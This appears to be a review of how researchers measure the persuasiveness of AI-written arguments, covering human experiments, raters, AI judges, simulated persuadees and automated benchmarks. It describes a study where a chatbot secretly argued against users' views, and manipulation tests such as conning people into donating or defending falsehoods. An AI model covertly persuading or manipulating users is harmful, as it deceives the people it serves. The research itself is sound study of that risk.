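| Alone (no partner) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders changed accuracy by about 8 points in each direction. Each answer was scored as right or wrong, and people who went along with a bad argument reduced their own chance of a bonus.

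In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment because Schoenegger and colleagues reused the earlier human persuaders. Participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, so differences between the two groups could account for part of the gap.

Donations are closer than quiz answers to the behaviour that campaigns care about. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 increased gifts by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The 18 fundraisers were a strong comparison group. They came from a British firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and they earned £140 an hour for the study.

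The first version of the paper, published in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence per person out of the £1 bonus, while the current version puts it at 14.7 pence. According to the June version, the AI increased both the share of people who gave something, by 6 percentage points, and the average gift among those who gave, by about 13 pence. The second figure compares only donors, and the people who donated after talking to an AI may differ from those who donated after talking to a fundraiser. Random assignment protects against such differences only when the comparison includes everyone, even those who gave nothing.

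### Eight weeks of exposure

In all these experiments, the researchers presented the argument to people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the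 normal version, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical survey experiment.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. If the proposal had been a ballot measure paying $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed 21%.

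Part of the explanation is that 40% of the stealth group never saw any text about basic income. That share would have been higher, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

Velez and colleagues could not just drop the people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade, because people who chat about jobs and money may differ from those who don't. Instead, they divided the average effect in the stealth group, 0.034 standard deviations, by the increase in the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation, which was 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so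 the rarity of persuasive conversations can't fully explain why the stealth effect was smaller.

The stealth conversations also said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while a stealth user might have read the chatbot's last remark on basic income weeks before the final survey. The stealth effect was larger, at 0.099, among people who'd had a natural opening for the topic within a day of that survey. These people weren't a random subgroup, though, so this is only a hint that timing matters.

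Repetition can make a persuader less effective. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. When people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for the human persuaders.

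### How far to trust the answers

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because people who read about an unrelated topic such as skiing can't tell which answer the researchers want. The risk is probably greatest when the persuasion is obvious. In the basic income experiment, people in the open conversation had a much stronger sense that it was meant to persuade them than people who chatted about autumn, by 1.55 standard deviations. Politeness could therefore explain some of the open conversation's large effect.

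Politeness is probably a minor factor. Bai and colleagues cite an investigation by the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, which suggests that participants in online survey experiments don't usually adjust their answers out of politeness. In the quiz, people also had a financial reason not to do so, because pleasing a persuader who was wrong reduced their chance of a bonus. Comparisons between two persuasive messages are also fairly safe from this problem, because readers of both can guess the purpose equally well.

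People's desire to be consistent can cause the opposite error. Someone who has just answered 40 may feel foolish answering 60 five minutes later, and the experiment will then understate the effect. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own results, in which most people moved by one point on the seven-point scale or not at all. But weak arguments would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show whether consistency was the cause.

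Researchers can avoid the problem by not asking for a first answer, but in the worked example this nearly triples the sample needed. They can also ask for the first answer days or weeks in advance, or use several questions with 101-point scales, so that people can't easily remember what they said. They can test for the problem by asking only some participants the first question and checking whether the effect differs. A 2021 paper by Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston, which Bai and colleagues cite in support of their design, is reassuringly titled "Increasing precision without altering treatment effects".

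Attitude scales also have a maximum, so a person who starts at 98 out of 100 can rise by only 2 points, however good the argument. In their first two experiments, Bai and colleagues therefore excluded people who scored above 95. They did this before random assignment, which kept the groups comparable, but the results apply only to people who scored 95 or below. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever view a person already held, so nearly everyone had room to move in the direction it argued for.

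Ceiling effects can change a study's conclusions. Schoenegger and colleagues repeated their analysis without 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, which left little room for persuasion to improve accuracy. Claude's lead over the humans in arguing for right answers fell from 3.5 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant, but its lead in arguing for wrong answers remained.

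### What happens after the survey

Most experiments measure attitudes within minutes, and much of the effect may not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, typically 10 months after the conversation in the first two experiments and 5 months in the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much they gave.

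More of the change remains after shorter delays. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The team had also planned a second survey on basic income, four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted.

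An effect that fades within months can still matter if people vote the next day. Researchers can measure how quickly it fades with a second survey, although this costs more and some participants won't come back.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the paid volunteers who took part, but other people might respond differently. Researchers can recruit a sample that matches the population on gender, race and age, as Bai and colleagues did for their third experiment, but it will still consist of people who do surveys for money. Recruiting from the electoral roll doesn't solve the problem either. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The people in the final experiment were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

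The bigger problem with paying people is probably that they read arguments they would otherwise ignore. A survey experiment estimates how an argument affects people who read it. To predict its effect on a country, researchers would also need to know how many people would read it unpaid. That number could be small, since the chatbot managed to bring up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, even though those people were earning $4 a week for having at least ten of them.

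Changes in what people say can differ from changes in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both in its petition experiments. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their real name and email address on a separate website. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the corresponding correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

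A moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected with so few points to compare, especially as the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. But giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7.

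Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. In a check, ceiling effects did not explain this difference. The supporters needed little persuading, but many of them would not have signed without the conversation, and an attitude survey would have missed most of that effect.

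## Can ordinary readers or AI models stand in for experts and participants?

Expert coders are scarce and experiments can need thousands of participants, so researchers often use substitutes. Ordinary readers and AI judges stand in for experts by judging texts, while simulated persuadees stand in for participants by reporting whether their own positions have changed. So far, the substitutes have reproduced experts' judgments much better than participants' changes of mind.

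### Ordinary readers

The usual method is to show people two texts and ask which is more persuasive. This is easier than scoring one text at a time, because readers don't have to agree on what a six out of seven means. Researchers then combine a large number of these choices into a ranking.

Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 2 write short arguments that climate change is real. They told it to take a different approach each time, such as giving facts, expressing trust, offering emotional support or appealing to a shared identity. Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw each pair of arguments side by side and picked the more convincing one. Some pairs included a deliberately weak argument to catch careless workers, and removing those workers left 2,016 judgements.

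To rank the approaches, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each approach a strength, p, and assumes that:

probability that readers prefer i to j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If facts had a strength of 3 and shared identity a strength of 1, readers would prefer the factual argument 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. Facts came first by a wide margin among the approaches the team asked for.

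The workers agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.52. The published ranking uses only the pairs on which at least 80% of them agreed. This leaves out the hard cases, but including more of them changed the ranking very little.

These workers had no codebook and gave no reasons, so the procedure is closer to a vote than to expert coding. It doesn't measure attitude change either, because nobody asked the workers what they thought about climate change before and after reading. A worker who already accepts the science might pick the argument they think would persuade a sceptic, or just the one they like.

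Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, used readers a little closer to experts. They recruited people online who had a degree in the arts or humanities, assuming that such people have practice in analysing texts. The dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs, each made up of a short text, such as a news excerpt or a remark from a debate, and a language model's rewrite meant to sound more or less persuasive. For each pair, three readers chose which version used more persuasive language, with no option to call a tie, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

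Their alpha was 0.61, well above what the three experts reached on the posts about water bottles. But the task was easier, because a model had rewritten one text in each pair to create a difference. The team also had a batch of judgements redone if two readers' kappa was 0.2 or lower, so some of the agreement comes from this selection.

The readers usually noticed when a model had toned a text down, but they were less reliable at recognising versions meant to be stronger. For texts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, the readers' majority choices matched the models' instructions no better than chance. This is a little worrying because those texts are the closest in the dataset to ordinary arguments between people.

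Pauli and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict the readers' average rating for a pair of texts. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.845, compared with 0.388 for a prediction based only on which text was longer. The trained scorer can rate new texts at almost no cost. The team used it to show that Llama 3 wrote much more persuasive-sounding text when told it was a tabloid journalist than when told it worked for a scientific magazine.

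That result helps explain what the scores mean. The researchers set out to measure a style of writing, and they state that they don't measure whether it succeeds.

### How a ranking can be stable when readers disagree

Readers agreed far less in a 2026 study by Robinson, Williams and colleagues. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* compared 22 debaters: 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, built by setting up each of three models in three ways. The debaters took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Online readers then compared excerpts from two debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments, or rated the two equal. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, giving 9,702 judgements.

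Agreement between readers was low (alpha = 0.188), so one reader's choice did little to predict another's. Yet all nine AI systems ranked above all 13 students, and the researchers consider the overall ranking very stable. They attribute the disagreement to real differences in taste rather than carelessness.

Both things can be true. Suppose readers prefer one debater's excerpts 60% of the time. Two readers picked at random will agree on only 52% of comparisons (0.6² + 0.4²), which is barely better than tossing coins. But each debater in this study appeared in 882 judgements. The typical chance error in a 60% win rate is then:

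√(0.6 × 0.4 / 882) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

So the average can reliably detect a preference that barely shows in any two people's answers. (The real error is somewhat larger than this, because seven people judged the same excerpts and their answers aren't fully independent.) The low alpha therefore matters much less for ranking debaters than for scoring one excerpt.

To show that their ranking of debaters was stable, Robinson and colleagues compared it with separate rankings from readers of different politics, ages and genders. Agreement was 0.99 for left-leaning readers and 0.92 for right-leaning ones. It was lowest, at 0.78, for the 58 readers over 70. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each group's judgements also count towards the overall ranking, and left-leaning readers supplied almost half of all judgements. Comparing rankings from two random halves of the readers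 would have been a better test. The team also gives no margins of error, so the order of two neighbouring debaters may be due to chance, but the gap between the AI systems and the students is probably real.

A stable ranking can still depend heavily on what readers are asked. In the same debates, a debater formally lost by accepting the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. The student with the best formal record came only 15th in the readers' ranking. But the formal result is also flawed, because a debater who never gives in can't lose.

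### AI judges

An AI judge usually gets the same definitions and scale as a human coder. It imitates the expert or crowd worker who would otherwise have rated the text.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now long out of date, score 304 debate posts on 15 qualities. Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts had already scored the same posts on the same qualities. The team also had 108 students score posts, using simpler definitions.

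The experts' agreement across all the qualities together had an alpha of 0.40. PaLM 2's agreement across three runs was 0.98 or 0.99 when it gave only a score, and 0.76 to 0.78 when it also had to explain its reasoning. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues take this as a sign that models can give more consistent ratings than people. However, running one model three times is like asking one expert the same question three times, which doesn't measure agreement among different experts.

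The more useful comparison is between the models and the experts. The team calculated the models' agreement with human raters only from posts on which all three raters in a human group had given the same score. For the experts, that left between 53 and 136 of the 304 posts, depending on the quality. These are presumably the easy cases, so PaLM 2's agreement, which was as high as 0.71 on some qualities, can't be compared with the 0.40. Even on these posts, GPT-3.5 tended to contradict the experts about whether an argument gave enough support for its conclusion.

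The team also added the models' scores to the experts' one run at a time and recalculated alpha for the enlarged panel, which allows a fairer comparison. A model that agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other would have left alpha at about 0.40. Adding one run of PaLM 2 lowered it to 0.37, and adding one of GPT-3.5 lowered it to about 0.3. So PaLM 2 agreed with the experts slightly less than another expert would have, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them clearly less.

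Alpha rose to 0.50 when the panel included five runs of PaLM 2 alongside three experts. The team counts this as a significant improvement in agreement. But ten of the panel's 28 possible pairs of raters compare PaLM 2 with itself.

Newer models do better, at least with debate speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 631 speeches averaging about 600 words. Human expert debaters delivered 152 of them, and older automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen experienced raters had already scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

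The researchers replaced one rater in each pair of human raters with a model and checked whether agreement fell. For some models it didn't, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other. The best model judges also ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as the average human rater did.

Qwen and people both gave the human debaters about 4 on average, but Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a very early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Using Qwen to decide which speech is better usually works, but using it to decide whether a speech is good enough would reject many that people found acceptable.

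Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, which were rated by the best judge from each of five model families. All five judges rated them above the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so this finding depends entirely on the judges. They had done well on an earlier test, but the machine-written speeches in it were mostly bad and easy to tell from the human ones. That test doesn't show whether the judges can do the harder task of ranking two excellent speeches as people would.

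### Simulated persuadees

A model simulating a participant gets a description of the person to play, then an argument or a whole conversation. It usually gives a position before and after, so the output looks just like data from an experiment on attitude change.

Breum and colleagues showed readers only climate arguments that had already convinced a language model. A second copy of Llama 2 played a climate sceptic, read one argument and answered yes or no when asked if it was now convinced. The researchers ran 100 of these conversations for each approach and each of three levels of stubbornness.

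The researchers set how stubborn the sceptic was through its instructions, for example by telling it "You are difficult to convince". Changing from an easily persuaded sceptic to a moderate one cut the success rate by 48%, and changing from moderate to stubborn cut it by a further 73%. Because the researchers can make the success rate almost whatever they like, it doesn't by itself measure how persuasive the arguments would be to real people, and only the comparison between approaches could apply to real people.

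The moderate sceptic's results partly matched those of the human readers. Facts, trust, support and respect were the top four approaches for both, but readers put facts far ahead of everything else, while facts came fourth for the sceptic. Only trust and support worked on the sceptic more than half the time. The readers also saw only arguments that had already persuaded the sceptic, so the study can't rule out that they would have liked some of the rejected ones just as much.

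*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports the same experiment on people and on language models. Participants answered questions before and after reading a statement or talking to a chatbot about climate change and plastic waste. The analysis covered 1,129 American adults, 1,129 simulated participants given those adults' traits, and 1,200 synthetic participants with invented profiles.

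The simulations greatly exaggerated the effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard chatbot raised real people's support for climate policies by about 1.4 points, the simulated participants' support by 5.0 points and the synthetic participants' by 10.1. Giving a model a real person's traits therefore reduced the exaggeration, but the effect was still more than three times too large.

The simulations also showed no sign of identifying the best strategy, which would have made their exaggeration tolerable. The experiment compared four strategies: appealing to people's future selves, appealing to morality, suggesting specific actions, and letting the model choose. Across these, the synthetic participants' final support for climate policies had a correlation of −0.91 with real participants' support. Taken literally, this means that strategies that did better in simulation tended to do worse with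 real people. But with only four strategies, the correlation wasn't statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

This matters because Doudkin and colleagues had already used simulated people to choose their strategies. Before recruiting anyone, they tested a longer list on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four strategies that did best. Scientific information was among those they dropped. If simulated people undervalue facts, as the sceptic simulated by Llama 2 seems to have done, the pretest may have excluded a strategy that would have worked on real people. This remains unknown because no real participant received that strategy.

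The online discussions Chen and colleagues used also came from ChangeMyView. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the original poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Answering "no" every time would have been wrong in 50% of cases, and the models were wrong in 41% to 46%. The most accurate was GPT-5.5, a recent and capable model, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

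The models also made different kinds of mistake, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite persuaded too often and GLM-4.7 not often enough. Even so, they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so taking the majority view of several models would not help much.

The models shared some errors. They favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, but people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of people and, on average, 24% of models, although there were only about 60 such replies.

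Small changes in the instructions had large effects. All eight models became harder to convince when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini's errors nearly reversed. In the poster's role, it wrongly changed its mind in 38% of all cases and wrongly held out in 8%. As an observer, it wrongly predicted a change of mind in 9% and wrongly predicted none in 38%.

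The models had no information about the posters beyond the post itself, and a human stranger might struggle with the same task. But researchers who replace participants with models usually face the same limitation, and Anthropic's attempt to automate its own experiment failed in a similar way.

### Nine automated tests of the same models

AI judges and simulated persuadees have become common anyway, because they are cheap and fast and researchers can use them to test kinds of manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), a review led by Kamile Dementaviciute of Ghent University, lists 30 fully automated methods from 27 papers. Researchers have checked only some of these methods against people. Agreement was strong for those that score arguments and mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which is roughly what the studies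 above suggest.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie tested whether the automated methods agree with one another. They adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. When a test needed someone to persuade, they used GPT-4.1 mini, and when it needed a judge, they used GPT-4o.

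The last column of the table gives the correlation between each test's ranking of the models and the models' general capability, which the team measured with one exam on knowledge and reasoning and another on following instructions.

| Test | What the model has to do | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a debatable claim | Persuadee's rating of the claim, before and after | 0.90 |
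| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | AI judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Persuadee's stated intentions, before and after | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Scorer trained on Persuasive-Pairs | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | Persuadee's words, checked by an AI judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | AI judge | 0.50 |
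| MakeMePay | Con someone into donating money | Amount the persuadee gives | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a falsehood | Persuadee's answer to a question | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group | Other debaters' answers | Left out as unreliable |

No people took part, and the researchers don't claim to know which test is right. Agreement between the tests wouldn't have shown which one is right, but because the tests reliably disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing.

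The tests ranked the models very differently. The team compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between pairs was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven models came first in at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another.

Random noise probably doesn't explain the low agreement between the tests. When Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's questions in half and scored the halves separately, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 or higher in the eight reliable tests. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average agreement only to 0.29. With just fifteen models, that estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.00 to 0.50), but even 0.50 would be poor agreement for tests that are supposed to measure the same ability.

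Most of the agreement between the tests came from the weaker models, since nearly every test ranked the smallest ones near the bottom. Among the five large models that the team accessed through their providers, average agreement was zero. Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but regulators care most about these models.

The choice of judge seems to explain little of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced almost the same rankings in two of the three tests that used a second judge, and a fairly similar ranking in the third. Rationale was the only one of those tests with published human verdicts, and GPT-4o matched 77% of the 211 available, a kappa of 0.62. The choice of simulated person mattered more in at least one test, Reduce Meat, which uses one persona who is easy to persuade and one who is hard. The rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30.

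Whether the tests agree may depend most on what the model has to do. Five of the reliable tests involve open persuasion, and their average agreement with one another was 0.56. The other three, MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, involve manipulation, and their average agreement was 0.03. Grouping the tests by what produced the score, such as an AI judge or the persuadee's own report, revealed no clear pattern. However, none of the 18 groupings the researchers tried was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

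General capability accounts for some of the agreement among the open tests. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models is closer to the rankings from the two capability exams than to the ranking from any other persuasion test. A more capable model should be able to argue better, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that two tests can agree simply because more capable models score higher on both. After the team removed the part of each ranking that capability could predict, average agreement among the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

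Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so it scored zero, the same as a model that tried every time and failed. Leaving refused attempts out of the scores raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.34.

Those figures cover only open refusals, but models can also avoid a task without openly refusing. In the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When it did defend the falsehood, it convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Some of that success could come from selection, if the model mainly defended the falsehoods that were easiest to defend. Counting only the paragraphs that defended the falsehood, for every model, raised the test's average agreement with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

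A low score on a manipulation test can mean that a model is bad at manipulating people or that it is unwilling to try. Developers can tell which by testing the model before its final safety training. Outside researchers usually have access only to the released version, so at best they can report refusals separately from failures, including refusals the model doesn't state.

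## How common is expert coding?

We don't know whether expert coding is the most common way to judge AI-written arguments. None of the surveys discussed below supports that claim, and several provide evidence against it, but none covers every kind of study. Social psychologists do much of the research on AI persuasion, but that doesn't show that they usually grade the arguments themselves.

Psychologists, computer scientists and AI companies also tend to study persuasion in different ways, so expert coding can dominate one literature and hardly appear in another.

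### Experiments with people

Wardle, Brown and Scales make the most direct statement about frequency in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (*Media and Communication*, July 2026). They write that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and measure it in randomised trials, with surveys before and after the message. They call such experiments "the most commonly used method" in published research on persuasion by language models.

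Wardle and colleagues agree that the literature comes mostly from social psychology. But they say social psychologists mainly run experiments and judge whether an argument worked by how participants respond.

They didn't count the studies themselves. Their description of the field cites the 2025 meta-analysis of language models' persuasive power and the survey by Noels and colleagues, so their article isn't independent evidence. They are mainly interested in chatbots that talk people out of false beliefs, and they set aside research on using models to create or target disinformation. They also think the field relies too heavily on before-and-after experiments, so they have some reason to stress how common these are. Still, they would be unlikely to make that complaint if most researchers were coding texts.

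The first version of the survey by Noels and colleagues, from November 2024, lists 30 studies published between 2022 and 2024 and marks the kinds of result each one reported. These marks allow a rough count of the studies reporting each kind. A study can have several marks, so the counts add up to more than 30.

| Kind of result | Studies with a mark, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Engagement and detection | 20 |
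| Perceived effectiveness | 18 |
| Opinion change | 14 |
| Behavioural intention | 13 |
| Agreement and classification | 11 |
| Technical metrics | 4 |
| Change over time | 3 |

These categories don't distinguish beliefs from attitudes, which presumably both count as opinions. One column covers what people intend to do, but none covers what they did. There is also no column for expert coding or features of the text. "Technical metrics" comes closest, but it misses some work on text features. For example, the survey describes a study that compared the reading difficulty and tone of AI and human arguments, but the study has no mark in that column.

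If the table is accurate, researchers asked how persuasive a message seemed more often than they measured a change of opinion. Nine studies are marked for both, nine only for perceived effectiveness, five only for opinion change, and seven for neither.

Part of this gap comes from how the columns divide the results. The experiment on GPT-3 propaganda measured an effect on attitudes, but its mark is under "agreement and classification", not "opinion change". Twenty-two of the 30 studies have a mark in at least one of those two columns, though some of the eight marked only under "agreement and classification" may have measured something other than attitudes, such as whether readers could classify a text correctly.

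Some of the marks also look wrong. Bai and colleagues measured support for policies before and after people read a message, yet their row has no mark for opinion change or for before-and-after measurement. Anthropic's experiment used the same design, and its row also lacks the before-and-after mark. Only three studies in the table have that mark, while nine are marked for long-term follow-up. That is hard to believe, because most experiments in this field end within minutes.

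The counts therefore show that opinion change and perceived effectiveness were both common, but not which was more common. They also stop in 2024, before many of the largest experiments.

### Why the surveys can't settle it

The survey's selection rules would produce a low number of marks for technical metrics however many studies judged persuasion from the text, so the four marks are not evidence that few researchers do this.

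The 2024 version covers experimental studies that directly tested how persuasive language models are. The current version by Noels and colleagues, which covers studies from January 2022 to October 2025, leaves out any study that assesses only the text. For example, a study in which five social psychologists coded 1,000 AI-written arguments wouldn't qualify if nobody measured the effect on an audience. Some of the included studies, such as those by Elhissoufi and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues, use expert raters. But the current version can't be used to find out how common pure expert coding is, because it excludes studies that rely on that method alone.

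This is consistent with the survey's purpose, which was to review evidence of how language models affect people. A codebook score isn't such evidence. For the same reason, the survey shouldn't be treated as a census of methods.

Suppose researchers had published 200 studies of AI-written arguments, of which 90 relied only on experts coding the texts, 60 measured the effect on participants, and 50 used only automated methods. Expert coding would be the most common method, but a survey of studies with participants would cover only the 60, and a review of automated methods only the 50. Even if both were complete, someone who combined them would miss the other 90 studies and wrongly conclude that nobody relies on expert coding alone.

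*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of automated methods, excludes evaluations that use experts, ordinary readers or participants, so it can't show what share of all research is automated.

Meta-analyses filter studies in a similar way, because they need a comparable measure of an effect from each one. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, for example, compared AI and human persuaders by the resulting changes in people's perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It could not have used a study in which coders only counted rhetorical appeals.

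Dementaviciute and colleagues call studies with human participants "the traditional approach" to evaluating persuasiveness. They know the literature well, but they give no count. Tijl De Bie of Ghent University co-wrote both their paper and the survey by Noels and colleagues.

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025; updated March 2026) is a broader survey, covering more than 150 articles on computational persuasion. It is more useful here because it doesn't exclude studies that judge only the text. The researchers started from a few foundational papers and followed citations backwards and forwards. They included work that dealt directly with persuasion or laid important groundwork for it, and left out papers in which persuasion wasn't a main aim.

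Bozdag and colleagues sort evaluation into three kinds: programs trained on human judgements of arguments, people evaluating what a language model has written or said, and automatic methods doing the same. Experts could take part in the first two, but the paper doesn't treat expert coding as a separate category. That would be surprising if expert coding were the most common method in the papers they read.

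Coding studies may exist in communication or psychology journals. This search could easily miss them, because following citations from computer science papers mostly leads to more computer science. The team has published a spreadsheet of the papers it included and excluded, with reasons, so someone could at least count the methods used in that collection.

### Where people do judge the texts

Computer scientists who study the quality of arguments routinely have people judge texts. Bozdag and colleagues describe the traditional procedure, in which researchers collect human judgements, either scores for single arguments or choices between two, then train a program to predict them and test it on arguments it hasn't seen. For pairs, researchers report how often the program picks the same argument as people did. For scores, they report the correlation between the program's scores and people's.

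This is much closer to expert coding than the psychologists' experiments are, because nobody's attitude needs to change. However, the annotators, who supply the judgements, are often not experts.

The survey by Bozdag and colleagues lists 14 datasets and tests for evaluating persuasiveness, which fall into these groups:

| What provides the score | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of arguments, used to train or test a scoring program | 6 | IBMRank-30k, Persuasive-Pairs |
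| People's ratings of a language model's arguments | 2 | OpenAI's ChangeMyView test |
| A mixture of human judgements, an AI judge and automatic text measures | 1 | PersuasionBench |
| An AI judge or a simulated persuadee | 2 | Breum and colleagues' climate conversations |
| The result of a game or a payment | 3 | MakeMeSay, MakeMePay |

None of the six collections in the first row relies on specialists in persuasion. Two record the choices online workers made between pairs of debate posts. Wachsmuth and colleagues later compared those choices with their experts' scores. IBM's three collections also used crowd workers. The arts and humanities graduates who annotated Persuasive-Pairs come closest to being specialists, but they had no training in a detailed codebook.

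Another popular source of data, the forum ChangeMyView, has no annotators. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind, and researchers use these awards as labels, although there is no control group. Bozdag and colleagues warn that the awards also depend on the topic, the poster's stubbornness and the forum's customs.

Some studies in this literature use expert coding, but on a much smaller scale than crowdsourcing. The three experts in the water-bottle study scored 304 arguments, while IBMRank-30k contains about 30,000. By number of arguments scored, crowdsourcing is far more common than expert coding. It is harder to say which is more common by number of papers, because each paper counts equally, whatever its size.

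Robinson and colleagues say that existing evaluations typically use either human judgements of an argument's rhetorical appeal or automated analysis of its structure. They too do not mention expert coding as a usual choice.

Labelling persuasive techniques is a different task, and including it could make coding look much more common. Researchers have written many lists of techniques for coders or programs to find. Bozdag and colleagues describe lists of 10 strategies (some specific to asking for donations), eight strategies, 22 techniques found in memes, and 40 techniques grouped under 13 broader strategies. They conclude that the field still has no single list that works across contexts.

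These labels describe a text but don't record whether it is persuasive. Most of this work also concerns text written by people. A study that codes fear appeals in human-written propaganda doesn't show how researchers usually judge the persuasiveness of AI-written arguments.

### A count from a neighbouring field

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) counted the evaluation methods used in research on text generation. No comparable count exists for research on persuasion. The researchers collected 14,171 papers from four computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Three language models read each paper and answered yes-or-no questions about its methods, including whether people had evaluated the generated text and whether AI judges had. After filtering, 3,334 papers remained.

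About 95% of these papers used automatic metrics, such as how many words an output shares with a reference text. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. The share using AI judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

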